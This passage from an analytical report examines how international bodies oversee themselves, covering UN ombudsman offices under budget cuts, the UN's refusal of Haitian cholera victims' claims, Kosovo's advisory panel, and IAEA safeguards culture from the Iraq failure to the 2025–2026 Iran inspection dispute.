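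The United Nations (2026) published the organizations' joint reply on 12 June 2026. They welcomed the review, asked for more evidence that mediation was cost-effective and supported most of the eight formal recommendations. They resisted giving staff representatives a part in choosing and dismissing the ombudsman, the recommendation that would most reduce the executive head's control. One organization rejected it, saying it could compromise the neutrality of independent oversight. This objection has some merit, since a staff union can have its own interests in a dispute, but an executive who chooses the ombudsman alone is surely a bigger threat to neutrality.

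The rest of the reply was agreeable but vague, and it did not name the organizations whose views it reported. On Roscher's call for written terms of reference, it said that organizations had either already adopted them or were not among those addressed. Roscher had found none at ICAO and UNRWA a few months before, though the two may have adopted them since. On contracts, the reply said that several organizations had confirmed that they appointed ombudsmen for full terms, but it did not mention the four that Roscher had criticized.

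### More cases, less money

Budget cuts increased demand for these offices while shrinking some of them. In October 2025 Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a regular budget of $3.238 billion for 2026, 15.1 percent below the approved 2025 level, according to Global Issues' *UN faces ‘race to bankruptcy’ as Guterres unveils sharply reduced 2026 budget* (2025). On 30 December the General Assembly adopted a budget of about $3.45 billion, the research institute IISD reported. In a UN survey, 74 percent of the organizations that responded expected to change their programmes in 2026, up from 63 percent in 2025, according to the staff federation FICSA's *51st Session of the High Level Committee on Management*. Organizations reported concentrating on their core mandates and reducing their presence in individual countries.

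The ombudsman office for the five agencies handled 830 cases in 2025, 17 percent more than in 2024 and nearly twice as many as in 2016, although the agencies' workforce had shrunk by 6 percent in a year. For the first time since its mediation programme began in 2020, more mediations concerned jobs and careers than relations with supervisors. Cases involving prohibited conduct, such as harassment or abuse of authority, rose from 8 to 12 percent of the total. Some visitors said they were afraid to complain about their workload because they might be the next to lose their jobs.

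The UN refugee agency downgraded its ombudsman's post in 2025, and WHO left key ombudsman posts vacant. The ethics adviser at UN Women left on 1 July, leaving a temporary junior analyst as the only person in the ethics function. Management was still reviewing the function's structure, according to UN Women (2026). Until 30 June, the adviser had also been alternate chair of the Ethics Panel, responsible for reviewing retaliation decisions that Secretariat staff disputed.

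OIOS asked for no new posts for 2026, although its internal audit division was five posts short of what its plan required. OIOS (2026) reported that no inappropriate limits on scope had impeded its work. By that account, no subject was off limits, but an office short of investigators still has to choose which allegations not to investigate.

### Help for one person at a time

The confidential channels often work for individuals. In the five agencies, 81 percent of the mediations concluded in 2025 ended in a resolution, and about two-thirds took five hours or less. In a survey after cases closed, 84 percent of respondents said they would recommend the ombudsman's office, and 84 percent said the original problem had damaged their health or well-being. Of those who answered a follow-up question, 77 percent said talking to the office had reduced their stress. People who answer such surveys may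 be more satisfied than those who do not, but having a friendly conversation within two days is still much better than spending a year in litigation.

The help has clear limits. The office's example of a typical case is a country office that had to absorb a 30 percent funding cut. Managers announced the cut late on a Friday and then left for an off-site engagement. The ombudsman's staff explained how contracts end and, where appropriate, raised personal circumstances with management, but the outcome did not change for many of the staff.

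Confidentiality lets an ombudsman help people who would otherwise stay silent, but it also makes it hard to change the organization. In another case from 2025, several employees complained that their office treated national and international staff differently. They wanted to remain anonymous, so the ombudsman raised the matter without naming them. Management agreed to remind everyone to communicate respectfully, and the ombudsman ran a "Civility Café". If the complaint was about pay, promotion or who got the interesting work, a session on civility would not have fixed it. An anonymous complaint lets management choose the mildest interpretation, and the ombudsman cannot object in public without exposing the people who complained.

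Settlements have a similar effect. If ten people settle separate disputes with the same manager, each may be satisfied, but an eleventh has no judgment to cite. The ombudsman may see the pattern, but can report it only as a trend, and usually to the executive who appointed them. In 2025, all six recommendations from the five agencies' office began with "consider".

Tribunal judgments are public and binding, but they usually settle one person's dispute over one decision. A commentary in InDepthNews (2026) criticized a 2026 Dispute Tribunal ruling that had disappointed hundreds of staff. It argued that staff who could not challenge systemic decisions together, and had to wait until the harm occurred, would come to see the courts as "a mechanism of containment". The restriction has an ordinary legal reason, since courts generally are wary of judging policies before they hurt anyone. But a national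 civil service union that lost in court could turn to parliament or hold a legally protected strike, while UN staff can turn only to the organization's own political bodies, where they have no vote.

Better annual reporting would help without breaking confidentiality. Seven of the ten stand-alone ombudsman offices already publish reports in which nobody can identify a visitor. Roscher wanted every organization to send these reports to its governing body by the end of 2027, and suggested that management reply to them there. In their joint reply, the organizations generally agreed to send them, though some raised the need to protect personal data and one pointed out that member states set the boards' agendas. The privacy objection is weak, given how much the offices already publish. The point about agendas is fair, but member states could therefore add the reports to the agenda.

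## The cholera claims against the UN in Haiti

UN staff can take their grievances to a tribunal. The UN's agreements with host countries provide for a commission to hear claims from outsiders injured by its peacekeepers, but the UN has never set one up. After peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in October 2010, thousands of people asked for the commission that Haiti's agreement provided for. The UN refused to consider their claims. In 2016 it apologized and launched an appeal for donations, which raised about 5 percent of its target.

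### The camp above the stream

The UN Stabilization Mission in Haiti (MINUSTAH) had been in the country since 2004. In October 2010, nine months after an earthquake killed some 220,000 people, a new contingent of Nepalese soldiers moved into its camp at Meille, a village near Mirebalais. The camp stood above a stream where villagers got water for cooking and drinking. The stream feeds the Artibonite, Haiti's longest river.

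Haitian investigators traced the epidemic to 14 October, according to *Understanding the Cholera Epidemic, Haiti*, a 2011 study led by the French epidemiologist Renaud Piarroux. The first hospital patients were a family in Meille, and the investigators found ten more cases in the 16 houses nearest theirs. Five of six samples from patients in the village contained cholera bacteria. The investigators also saw a pipe carrying sewage from the camp into the river.

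*Report of the Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights* (Philip Alston, 2016) described a second release. (Special rapporteurs are unpaid outside experts who report to the UN on human rights.) On 16 or 17 October, a contractor's driver came to empty the camp's waste tanks, found the septic pit full and dumped the load, much of which ran into the stream. By the next morning many people downstream were infected. The dumping came too late to explain the first cases, but the leaking pipe could have caused them.

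Haiti has no record of earlier cholera, and Nepal had an outbreak just before the soldiers left. Sher Bahadur Pun (2011), a doctor in Nepal, questioned the link in a letter to the journal that had published Piarroux's study, but reported 72 confirmed cases in Nepal between August and October. Genetic sequencing later matched the Haitian strain to the Nepalese one, according to *Cholera in the Time of MINUSTAH* (2022).

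The epidemic made about 490,000 people ill and killed nearly 7,000 in its first year, according to *The United Nations Material Assistance to Survivors of Cholera in Haiti* (2017). By January 2019 the official count was about 819,000 cases and 9,789 deaths. Several studies suggest the true toll was higher.

In January 2011 Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon appointed a panel of scientists to find the source of the outbreak. They reported that human activity had contaminated the stream with a South Asian strain of cholera. But they added that poor water, sanitation and health care had let the disease spread, and that the outbreak was "not the fault of" any group or individual. UN officials relied on that phrase for years. In 2013 the same scientists wrote that people at the camp were the most likely source, and explained that they had meant only that nobody introduced cholera deliberately. Alston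 pointed out that the legal question was negligence, which the panel had not examined.

The UN improved its sanitation by installing 32 wastewater treatment plants in Haiti, and it made cholera vaccination compulsory for peacekeepers travelling to or from countries where the disease is endemic. But its internal auditors rated MINUSTAH's waste management unsatisfactory in 2015, and the UN was slow to publish the audit.

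### A commission on paper

The UN signs a status-of-forces agreement with each country that hosts a peacekeeping mission. Haiti's 2004 agreement provided for a standing claims commission to settle private-law claims against the mission that Haitian courts could not hear, unless the damage resulted from the mission's "operational necessity". *Access to Justice for Victims of Cholera in Haiti* notes that the agreement expressly covered illness and death "arising from or directly attributed to MINUSTAH". The commission was meant to fulfil the UN's duty under Section 29 of the 1946 Convention to provide a way to settle such disputes.

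The United Nations (2014) disclosed in a footnote to a letter to four of its human rights experts that no commission had ever been set up under any of these agreements. The UN and the host government must both consent to creating one. In practice, a review board inside each mission examines claims and recommends payment of those it thinks justified. Since 1998, General Assembly rules have set compensation by local standards, capped it at $50,000 for an injury, illness or death, and excluded payment for non-economic loss. The UN keeps its settlements confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether it treats similar claims alike.

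For a road accident, a local board is probably faster and cheaper than an international commission, but it is much less suitable when a claim could cost the UN hundreds of millions of dollars and implicate the mission's commanders.

On 3 November 2011, the Bureau des Avocats Internationaux, a Haitian law firm, and its American partner, the Institute for Justice & Democracy in Haiti, filed a claim for about 5,000 victims. They asked for a claims commission, a public apology, a national water and sanitation programme, and at least $100,000 for each death and $50,000 for each illness. Patricia O'Brien, the UN's chief lawyer, replied in February 2013 that the claims were "not receivable" under Section 29 because considering them would require "a review of political and policy matters". The claimants then asked for a mediator or a meeting. In July she refused both, so the UN's own lawyers had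 decided that nobody would hear the claims against it.

### Was it a private dispute?

The UN explained its reasons most fully in the 2014 letter. It took private-law disputes to be the kind that arise between two private parties, usually over contracts, the use of property or vehicle accidents. It said complaints about how a public authority makes or carries out policy should be resolved through diplomacy or a body created for the purpose, and that alleging negligence did not make them private. In the UN's view, the Haitians' complaints about how it screened troops, disposed of waste and tested water raised "broad issues of policy".

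The UN had also rejected claims before the cholera case. In 1996 it refused a request from Rwanda's government for a claims commission on behalf of fourteen citizens, who alleged that peacekeepers had failed to protect people during the genocide. It later rejected claims by relatives of people killed at Srebrenica in Bosnia, and by families exposed to lead in UN camps in Kosovo.

Alston found this reasoning "wholly unconvincing". The Haitians were seeking damages for illness and death caused by carelessness, and any company or landowner has a duty to keep its sewage out of other people's water. If having to look at internal policies made a claim political, hardly anyone could claim damages from the UN. The Rwandan and Srebrenica claims concerned peacekeepers' judgment in carrying out their central task, not how they disposed of sewage.

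The UN's argument is stronger against the claims about screening than against those about sewage. Whether to give preventive antibiotics to every soldier from a country with cholera is a question of general medical policy. The scientists' panel recommended antibiotics or screening, while the World Health Organization advised against mass treatment because it breeds resistance and had not been shown to work. But deciding whether a camp should have had a working septic pit doesn't require a review of global health policy. The UN could have rejected the screening claims and heard the sewage claims.

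The UN's lawyers never published the opinion behind its refusal of the claims. Several sources told Alston that the original advice had taken a rather different approach, though he could not confirm this. The legal office also told officials not to discuss responsibility in public, according to *Extracting Accountability*.

Officials and diplomats also feared the expense. At the claimants' rates, compensating everyone would have cost almost $40 billion, nearly five times the UN's annual peacekeeping budget. They worried too about encouraging other claims and making countries unwilling to provide troops. Alston replied that the UN could follow its own rules on compensation, pay a lump sum as it had in a 1965 settlement with Belgium, and treat deaths differently from illnesses. The 1965 settlement had expressly preserved the UN's immunity. Paying the maximum $50,000 for each of the 9,145 deaths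 recorded by mid-2016 would have cost about $457 million, not far above the $400 million that the UN soon proposed to spend. Local compensation standards would probably have produced a lower figure.

### *Georges v. United Nations*

Victims had no remedy left inside the UN, so they sued in New York in October 2013. The UN did not appear in court, but the U.S. government argued that the UN was immune. A district judge dismissed the case in January 2015, and the Second Circuit affirmed the dismissal in *Georges v. United Nations* (2016).

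The victims mainly argued that the UN could claim immunity only if it offered the remedies Section 29 required. The judges disagreed, because the Convention mentions only one exception to immunity, an express waiver by the UN, and they took this to exclude any others. They also found no words such as "if" or "provided that" tying immunity to the duty to provide remedies. The victims cited foreign rulings that made immunity depend on an alternative remedy, but the judges replied that these interpreted other treaties or national constitutions.

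The victims also argued that the UN had broken the Convention so seriously that it had lost the right to benefit from it. The court did not decide whether there had been a breach, because only a state party to the treaty could raise the point and no state had objected.

In theory Haiti could have done so. The UN pointed out in its 2014 letter that governments could use the dispute procedures in the Convention and the status-of-forces agreement. But Haiti was poorly placed to confront the UN while more than 7,000 UN troops and police were on its territory and it needed foreign money to fight cholera. Rwanda's experience also suggested that a formal request for a commission would achieve little.

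Letters Blogatory's *Case of the Day* (2016) argues that the ruling showed Alston was wrong to call the UN's position "legally indefensible", though it favors the UN offering victims some process. But the court ruled only that the victims could not sue. It did not consider whether their claims were private, which was the point Alston disputed.

### An apology and an appeal for donations

A draft of Alston's report leaked to the *New York Times* in August 2016, as the appeal judges were about to rule. On 19 August the UN promised a "new approach". That December, Ban apologized to Haitians for the UN's role and presented a plan, costing about $400 million over two years, to fight cholera and give material help to the people it had hurt most. The UN accepted "moral responsibility" but still denied legal liability.

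This distinction affected who would pay. The UN could have funded the plan through assessed contributions, the compulsory dues of its members, but it asked for voluntary contributions instead. Alston had pointed out that governments had funded only 18 percent of an earlier cholera plan, and asked why they would give more this time.

By June 2017 the UN's new trust fund for cholera in Haiti had raised about $2.7 million and had little more than $183,000 left, according to the Jamaica Observer's *UN seeks funds urgently for Haiti’s cholera* (2017). In April 2020, thirteen independent rights experts complained that it had raised $20.5 million and spent only $3.2 million, as reported in UN News' *UN committed to a ‘brighter future’ for Haiti* (2020). Its total reached $21.9 million, and by the end of 2025 it had 56 cents left, according to the UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Financial Reporting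 on Sources and Uses of Funds* (2026). The United States gave $10 million of the total, and Belize, Grenada and Palau gave $79 each.

Victims received no compensation payments. The two agencies running community assistance, UNDP and UNOPS, received about $12.3 million, or roughly $15 for each recorded case up to 2019. They spent it on shared projects such as water points, latrines, a youth centre and a solar-powered mill. The UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) said the assistance had reached 43 communities, and quoted a woman who was pleased that someone had finally asked what people there needed.

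*Violations of the Right to Effective Remedy*, a joint submission by the victims' lawyers and the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic, says that the UN ruled out individual payments without properly consulting victims. It also says that UNDP excluded organized victims' groups from consultations and listed their activities as a "risk". Shared projects are easier to run than payments to 800,000 people, many without medical records. But the families of the dead were a much smaller group. Some were still in debt for treatment and burials, and projects such as village latrines did not help them repay it.

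The UN replied to its critics that the trust fund was only one channel for funding the fight against cholera. By 2020, its spokesman said, the international community had invested more than $705 million in that fight in Haiti, including $139 million that the UN and its agencies had raised. This spending probably saved more lives than compensation would have, and Haiti went about three and a half years without a laboratory-confirmed case. The disease returned in October 2022, and by the end of 2024 Haiti had reported 88,456 suspected cases and 1,351 deaths. But the money, though useful, was aid. Donors could reduce it whenever they liked, and it did not depend on what any victim had lost.

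### Kosovo's advisory panel

In Kosovo the UN had set up a body that could examine complaints against it. The UN Interim Administration Mission in Kosovo (UNMIK) governed the territory after the 1999 war and established camps for displaced Roma, Ashkali and Egyptian families on land contaminated with lead. The families' representatives sought compensation in 2011, but the UN refused, saying the claim would require a review of how UNMIK had carried out its mandate.

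Some of the families had also gone to the Human Rights Advisory Panel, which the UN had created to examine alleged violations by UNMIK. In February 2016 the panel found UNMIK responsible for "compromising irreversibly the life, health and development potential" of the children who had complained. The panel could only advise, so its finding did not oblige the UN to pay the families.

Even so, a similar panel in Haiti could have given the victims two things they asked for in 2011: an impartial hearing, which they never got, and a public finding of responsibility. It would also have had to consider negligence, which Ban's scientists did not. Alston thought the UN arguably had a better defence in Kosovo, because the lead was there before it arrived, but the families there still got a reasoned finding against it.

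## Safeguards culture at the International Atomic Energy Agency

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verify that governments do not turn nuclear material meant for power stations or research into weapons. The agency calls this work safeguards, and people who call for an "IAEA for AI" usually have it in mind. Safeguards are not self-regulation, because the inspectors examine states, whereas the complaint panels, ombudsmen and tribunals of the World Bank and the UN examine the conduct of a treaty organization. The IAEA regulates itself in how it keeps its own inspectors honest and alert.

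The International Atomic Energy Agency has to ensure that its inspections are careful largely on its own. No outside body repeats them, no court would hear a claim that they were careless, and a government with something to hide will not complain that inspectors missed it. In 1991 it emerged that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme close to sites that the agency regularly inspected.

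### From declaration to conclusion

The IAEA applies safeguards in more than 180 states, as Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) explain in *A Four-Dimensional Picture of Nuclear Safeguards and Safeguards Culture*. Most of these states joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 as countries without nuclear weapons and signed a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The treaty's five recognized nuclear powers voluntarily accept inspections at some facilities, and three other states accept them on particular items.

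Under a comprehensive agreement, the government first declares how much nuclear material it has, of what kind and where, and hands over the designs of its nuclear facilities. Inspectors then audit the material much as accountants audit a warehouse. They divide a plant into areas and do a sum for each one:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If an area starts with 500 kilograms of nuclear material, receives 200, ships 190 and has 507 at the next stocktaking, 3 kilograms are unaccounted for. Some difference is normal because no measurement is exact. It becomes a serious anomaly if, after allowing for measurement error, it exceeds a "significant quantity", roughly what a state would need for one bomb. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms. The method works less well at large plants. If a tonne of plutonium passes through between stocktakings, a measurement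 error of 1 percent is 10 kilograms, so inspectors cannot tell from the books alone whether a bomb's worth is missing. Seals and cameras help make up for this, and inspectors come more often where a state could quickly turn the material into a weapon.

The Director General reports the agency's safeguards conclusions each year to the Board of Governors, which is made up of 35 states. When inspectors find an anomaly, the staff first try to resolve it with the government, and if that fails they take it to the board. The board, not the staff, decides whether a state has broken its agreement, and it can report the state to the UN Security Council.

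### How inspectors came to check only declarations

Trevor Findlay, a former Australian diplomat at the University of Melbourne, traces the failure in Iraq partly to safeguards culture, the shared habits and assumptions that shape how IAEA staff carry out safeguards. The model text for comprehensive agreements obliges the agency to ensure that safeguards cover "all source or special fissionable material in all peaceful nuclear activities" in a country, whether or not the government has declared it. When governments negotiated that text, South Africa proposed limiting safeguards to declared material. Findlay recounts in the university's magazine, Pursuit (2022), that the proposal failed because a state that meant to cheat could leave material out of its declaration. For the next two decades, inspectors nevertheless worked as if safeguards covered only declared material.

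*Transforming IAEA Safeguards Culture* (Findlay, 2021) divides the agency's culture into three levels, a scheme borrowed from Edgar Schein, a pioneer in the study of organizational culture. Artefacts are the visible products of an organization, which at the IAEA include its Statute and the safeguards agreements. Espoused values are those an organization professes, and the IAEA professed to serve international peace, defer to its member states and be an impartial technical body. Underlying assumptions are beliefs that staff take for granted and rarely put into words.

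In Findlay's account, inspectors' assumptions contradicted the artefacts, or visible parts, of the agency's culture. Inspectors believed that no state would deliberately break its agreement, least of all by running a secret nuclear programme beside its declared one. They saw their job as detecting any diversion of declared material to military use, and regarded looking for anything else as a "witch hunt". They also expected governments to object to special inspections, which the agency could legally request when it wanted to go beyond its routine visits.

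Rudolf Rometsch, who headed the safeguards department from 1969 to 1978, recalled that the negotiations of 1970 led to "a sort of dogma", if not a taboo, against designing inspections to find undeclared plants. Governments had begun to regret how much the treaty let inspectors do. As people forgot the negotiations, new inspectors learned not to look for undeclared plants without learning why. When Laura Rockwood joined the agency in 1985, she was surprised to find that even people in its legal office thought safeguards concerned only declared material. Roger Howsley, who worked for British Nuclear Fuels, once asked his director why inspectors verified only declared material, since nobody would divert that. The director tapped him on the head and said he would understand eventually.

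The staff's background and working conditions reinforced the habit of measuring material rather than asking what might be missing. Many inspectors were engineers, who found weighing and counting more satisfying than speculation. Member states in effect nominated them, so the agency did not choose them for their skill as investigators. In the early years it also gave them little training and filed their reports carelessly. Some inspectors doubted that the work mattered. A cartoon on one inspector's office wall compared safeguards to "wetting your pants while wearing a dark suit", which gives a warm feeling that nobody else notices. Others suspected that if they found a violation, governments or their own leaders would press them to ignore it or delay reporting it.

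Even the word "diversion" may have misled people. The agency took it from US agreements on material supplied to other countries, where the worry was that somebody would move the material from its proper place. The word hardly fits a hidden plant that runs on uranium mined at home.

Iraq took advantage of all this. By 1991 it had an entire nuclear fuel cycle separate from its declared installations but near them. One of its methods for enriching uranium, electromagnetic separation, was so inefficient that the United States had abandoned it after the Second World War, and few people thought to look for it. Warning signs included press reports of nuclear smuggling, unexplained events at Iraqi facilities and Saddam Hussein's public statements. Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 on suspicion that it was part of a weapons programme. Yet the agency gave Iraq no extra scrutiny. Its rules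 barred inspectors from considering press reports, and no state had previously committed a major violation, so the system seemed to work.

### Was culture to blame?

The failure also has political, legal and budgetary explanations. It started with politics, because Rometsch's dogma came out of a negotiation among governments that did not want intrusive inspections, and the staff obeyed it. John Carlson, who ran Australia's safeguards office for two decades, gives further reasons in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Book Review* of Findlay's work. The treaty had hugely increased the agency's workload, and the agency had no good techniques for finding hidden plants. It expected that a secret programme would need material from declared facilities, where inspectors would notice the loss. It also hoped that national intelligence services would find and report anything else. Both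 beliefs were reasonable in 1972, though the second was optimistic, because governments were reluctant to reveal their sources.

The legal explanation is weaker, because the agreements covered all material and, on paper, allowed special inspections. But routine inspections covered only declared facilities, so the law required inspectors to check that declarations were complete but gave them little practical means of doing so.

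A shortage of money also contributed. *Unleashing the Nuclear Watchdog* (Findlay, 2012), a study of the whole agency, describes a budget that for long periods did not grow in real terms. A tight budget explains why an organization puts off a difficult task, but not why the staff came to believe the task was not theirs.

Politics and practical difficulty created the limit on inspections, but the agency's culture best explains why no one reconsidered it. The legal office's assumptions are the strongest evidence, since its lawyers could read the agreements for themselves. A more suspicious inspectorate might still have missed Iraq's programme, and Iraq could have refused a special inspection, as North Korea did in 1993. But the staff could then have reported the refusal to the board.

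The evidence for culture is vulnerable to hindsight, because most of it consists of insiders' memories collected after 1991, when everyone knew what the inspectors should have asked. In 1993 Rich Hooper, who helped to shape the model agreement, spent a couple of weeks with David Fischer, an agency veteran, trying to find out why the system had developed as it did. He concluded that "there is no answer, it just is that way". Findlay considers this bafflement typical of how underlying assumptions form, but it is also what one would expect if "culture" were only a name for whatever other explanations leave unexplained. Findlay does not claim that culture was the sole cause, and the book-length version of his argument, *Transforming Nuclear Safeguards Culture* (Findlay, 2022), deals with political and organizational explanations before it turns to culture.

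### The repairs after 1991

The agency and its member states responded by changing the rules, the tools and the method. The main legal change was the Additional Protocol, a 1997 model text that states can add to their safeguards agreements. States that adopt it must report on their whole nuclear fuel cycle, from the uranium mine to the waste, and let inspectors visit more places. Tariq Rauf, a former senior IAEA official interviewed in *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure* (Gevorgyan, 2026), said that member states negotiated the protocol for about eighteen months and rejected some of the powers the agency wanted as infringements on national sovereignty.

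The Additional Protocol is voluntary, and some states have not signed it. The agency can eventually conclude that all nuclear material in a state with a protocol is in peaceful use. Without one, it can still draw that conclusion only about declared material, a limit it now states openly in its annual report.

Environmental sampling gave inspectors a way to detect undeclared nuclear material and activities. They wipe surfaces in and around a plant with cloths, and laboratories analyse the particles collected, which are too small to see. Enrichment changes the proportions of uranium's isotopes, so a little dust can show that a plant has enriched uranium further than its operator declared.

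The agency also began to use satellite images, press reports and intelligence from member states. Intelligence can help inspectors decide where to look, but Rauf pointed out that the agency cannot verify it independently. He added that the government supplying it often forbids the agency to show it to the accused state. The Ombudsperson for terrorism sanctions had similar trouble with secret evidence. Rauf thinks the agency may use intelligence as grounds for questions but needs its own evidence before going further.

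The most disputed change was to the method of inspection. Inspectors had followed the Safeguards Criteria, a list of checks for each type of facility that was the same in every country and that governments could read. Under the state-level concept, which the agency named in 2004, a group of inspectors and analysts assesses each country as a whole, works out the routes by which it could obtain material for a weapon, and plans inspections to cover them. Anna Weichselbraun, an anthropologist who did fieldwork in the section that trains inspectors, described the difficulties in an interview with Ballesteros (2020), *Anna Weichselbraun on Nuclear Safeguards Inspectors*. The agency rejected "possible" routes as too broad a standard and chose "plausible" ones, but inspectors complained that these were still too many, so it had them prioritize the quickest. The plausibility standard can also miss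 routes, because some states that cheated had chosen methods that the agency's engineers thought outdated.

Many member states disliked the new approach. Two countries with identical reactors might get different inspections, and neither can see the plan the agency has written for it. The analysts' judgments are harder to check than a measured quantity of nuclear material, and some governments equate judgment with bias. Rauf added that much of the impetus and some of the money came from the United States, including its nuclear weapons laboratories, so the debate became part of the rivalry between Washington and Moscow.

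The critics have a point about secrecy, but the uniform system had made it easy for Iraq to know what inspectors would check. Similarly, a government that could read its own plan could see which routes the agency was not watching. The agency could keep the country plans confidential and still publish the standards by which it judges evidence. Bytchkov and Carlson, who support the state-level concept, found that it still had no method for evaluating its effectiveness that member states could follow. They wanted one as clear as the old Criteria.

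### What is unknown about the culture now

Findlay thinks the culture has largely recovered. Inspectors now ask whether a declaration is complete as well as correct, and they work more closely with analysts. According to VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna, he said at the launch of his book in 2023 that shocks such as Iraq often cause major shifts.

But he bases this on the agency's documents, its handling of later cases and conversations with staff. He writes that what the staff take for granted today is "simply unknown". Only a comprehensive survey of a representative sample could find out. The staff he spoke to were dedicated, but some became defensive when he asked about culture, doubted that the idea was useful or feared that people would take it as criticism of national cultures. Weichselbraun found much of the work boring, as did the staff. This matters because inspectors who have found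 nothing wrong in a hundred visits must still be vigilant on the next one.

The agency has long promoted the study of culture elsewhere in the nuclear industry. NTI's *Reflections on Safeguards Culture* (2022) describes its guidance on nuclear safety culture and the security culture guidance modelled on it. In 2014 the agency told nuclear organizations to connect any major change to their culture, but it has never adopted a similar definition or strategy for its own safeguards staff. Carlson suggests this is because states are mainly responsible for safety and security, so the agency thinks of culture as something to encourage in others. Findlay repeated his call for an outside survey in 2022. The findings could embarrass management and give hostile governments material for criticism, but a survey would do much less harm than another failure like the one in Iraq.

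### The agency's rules for itself

The agency's founders did plan for self-regulation on physical safety. The agency's 1957 Statute applies its safety standards to its own operations, while states may choose whether to adopt them unless they receive the agency's help. The Statute also requires the agency's inspectors to examine its operations, to check that it follows its own health and safety rules and that nuclear material in its custody does not serve any military purpose. The agency must immediately correct any breach they find.

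The agency runs small nuclear operations of its own. At Seibersdorf, near Vienna, its laboratories analyse plutonium and uranium that inspectors bring back. In August 2008 pressure built up in a small sealed bottle there, and plutonium contaminated a storage room. Nobody was in the room, and the agency announced the accident itself. Internal oversight is probably adequate for a laboratory that handles small samples. However, the agency's standards call on governments to keep safety regulators independent of facility operators, while its own safety officials and laboratory managers ultimately answer to the same Director General.

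Staff rotation is the IAEA's main protection against inspectors who grow too comfortable. Most professional staff leave after about seven years, which brings in recent technical knowledge and makes it harder for a small group to run the department for decades. But rotation can also preserve a bad habit, as it probably did before 1991, when the people who remembered the negotiations left and newcomers copied their colleagues. Rotation also forces many inspectors to think about their next job, often with a government or company in their home country. Findlay recommends studying how other international organizations create "a loyal, permanent inspectorate". Longer careers would make inspectors less dependent on future employers, but would also bring in fewer newcomers.

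Inspected states have some control over who inspects them, since each government must accept the individual inspectors assigned to it. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its acceptance of several of the most experienced inspectors working there. The Director General protested, but Iran's safeguards agreement allowed the withdrawal.

The IAEA also has an internal oversight office, which audits and evaluates its programmes and investigates misconduct. It reports to the Director General and is separate from the UN office of the same name. Its auditors can establish whether inspectors did the planned work, but in Iraq before 1991 they would have found little wrong, because the plan itself was at fault. An ombudsman might hear from staff who doubt the plan, but Roscher found that the IAEA does not have one.

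Outsiders have reviewed the agency from time to time. Findlay's 2012 study, which Findlay describes as the first independent academic review, lists others by American government auditors, management consultants and a commission of eminent persons. It found the agency mostly effective and efficient. Day to day, however, the agency shares little about its safeguards work. Findlay sees this secrecy as useful because it stops member states from second-guessing every decision. But the secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to defend the agency when a government accuses it unfairly.

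### Iran and the pressure on impartiality

Iran has long made such accusations. *'Politicised Safeguards'*, a journal article on the dispute, describes Iranian objections to inspections of military sites and to the credibility of the agency's information. It also says relations deteriorated after Yukiya Amano of Japan became Director General in 2009. Many people thought Amano was closer to the United States than his predecessor had been, and Rauf said such perceptions are hard to remove. Rauf thought the agency had regained its reputation for technical independence under Rafael Grossi, the Argentine diplomat who took over in 2019.

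In 2025 the dispute became a war. The agency sent the board a critical report on Iran on 31 May, and on 12 June the board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to declare Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States later joined in. A second war, in which nuclear facilities were also attacked, began on 28 February 2026, again at about the time of an agency report, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Rauf denied that the reports were the basis for the attacks, but he understood why observers connected them. An inspectorate cannot control what governments do with its findings. If it softened them to prevent a war, it would return to the behaviour that its staff had feared from their leaders before 1991.

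Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since June 2025. By the agency's figures, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, a short technical step from the 90 percent used in weapons. Grossi has said that this could be enough for as many as ten bombs, but that this did not mean Iran had one. Inspectors should normally verify such material every month. According to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), the agency acknowledged in a confidential report of 13 November that it still could not verify the stockpile. It also did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had disclosed just before the 2025 war, or whether the plant held nuclear material. Inspectors were due to visit the plant on the day the attacks began. The agency has changed since 1991 in that it now tells its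 members plainly what it has not seen.

Iran replied that it could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening further attacks on its nuclear facilities, but promised to resume its obligations when conditions allowed. It also complained that the United States was offering up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme, and asked the agency to protect the confidentiality of its work. This worry is reasonable whatever Iran's motives, because inspectors learn where sensitive equipment is and most later leave the agency. They must still keep what they learned secret, but a state that expects to be bombed may not want to rely on that.

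At a board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). They cited Grossi's view that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, answered that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect, according to Iranian state broadcaster Press TV (*Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). Both can be right, because Iran still has a duty to accept inspections and one of the governments demanding them had bombed the places it wanted inspected.

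Such a board makes it hard for the staff to look impartial. Rauf said that Western members tended to discuss only Iran's shortcomings, while Russia and China stressed its cooperation. The United States also pays about a quarter of the regular budget and gives large extra sums. None of this proves that the United States changes what inspectors write, and the staff could hardly please both sides of the board by bending their findings. The risk of capture is greater in decisions that produce no published finding, such as which intelligence to follow up first.

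Grossi's candidacy for UN Secretary-General added an avoidable doubt about the agency's independence. He ran in 2026 while still in charge of monitoring Iran, as Steiner (2026) noted in *Von Wien nach New York?*, a profile in the Austrian newspaper Kurier. He promised to act independently as Secretary-General and said he already did so at the IAEA, according to *Гросси пообещал проявлять независимость на должности генсека ООН* (Саможнев, 2026), published in a Russian government newspaper. But a candidate needs nine votes in the Security Council and no veto from its five permanent members, who disagree about Iran.

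The Security Council had not chosen a secretary-general by the end of November. Leaked results of its tenth straw poll put three candidates ahead of the IAEA's Director General, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). There is no public evidence that the Director General's campaign changed any report on Iran. To avoid suspicion of such influence, the IAEA's member states could adapt the World Bank's job ban for Inspection Panel members and require a Director General to wait some years before seeking another post that depends on their votes.

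## Safety rules at CERN and ITER

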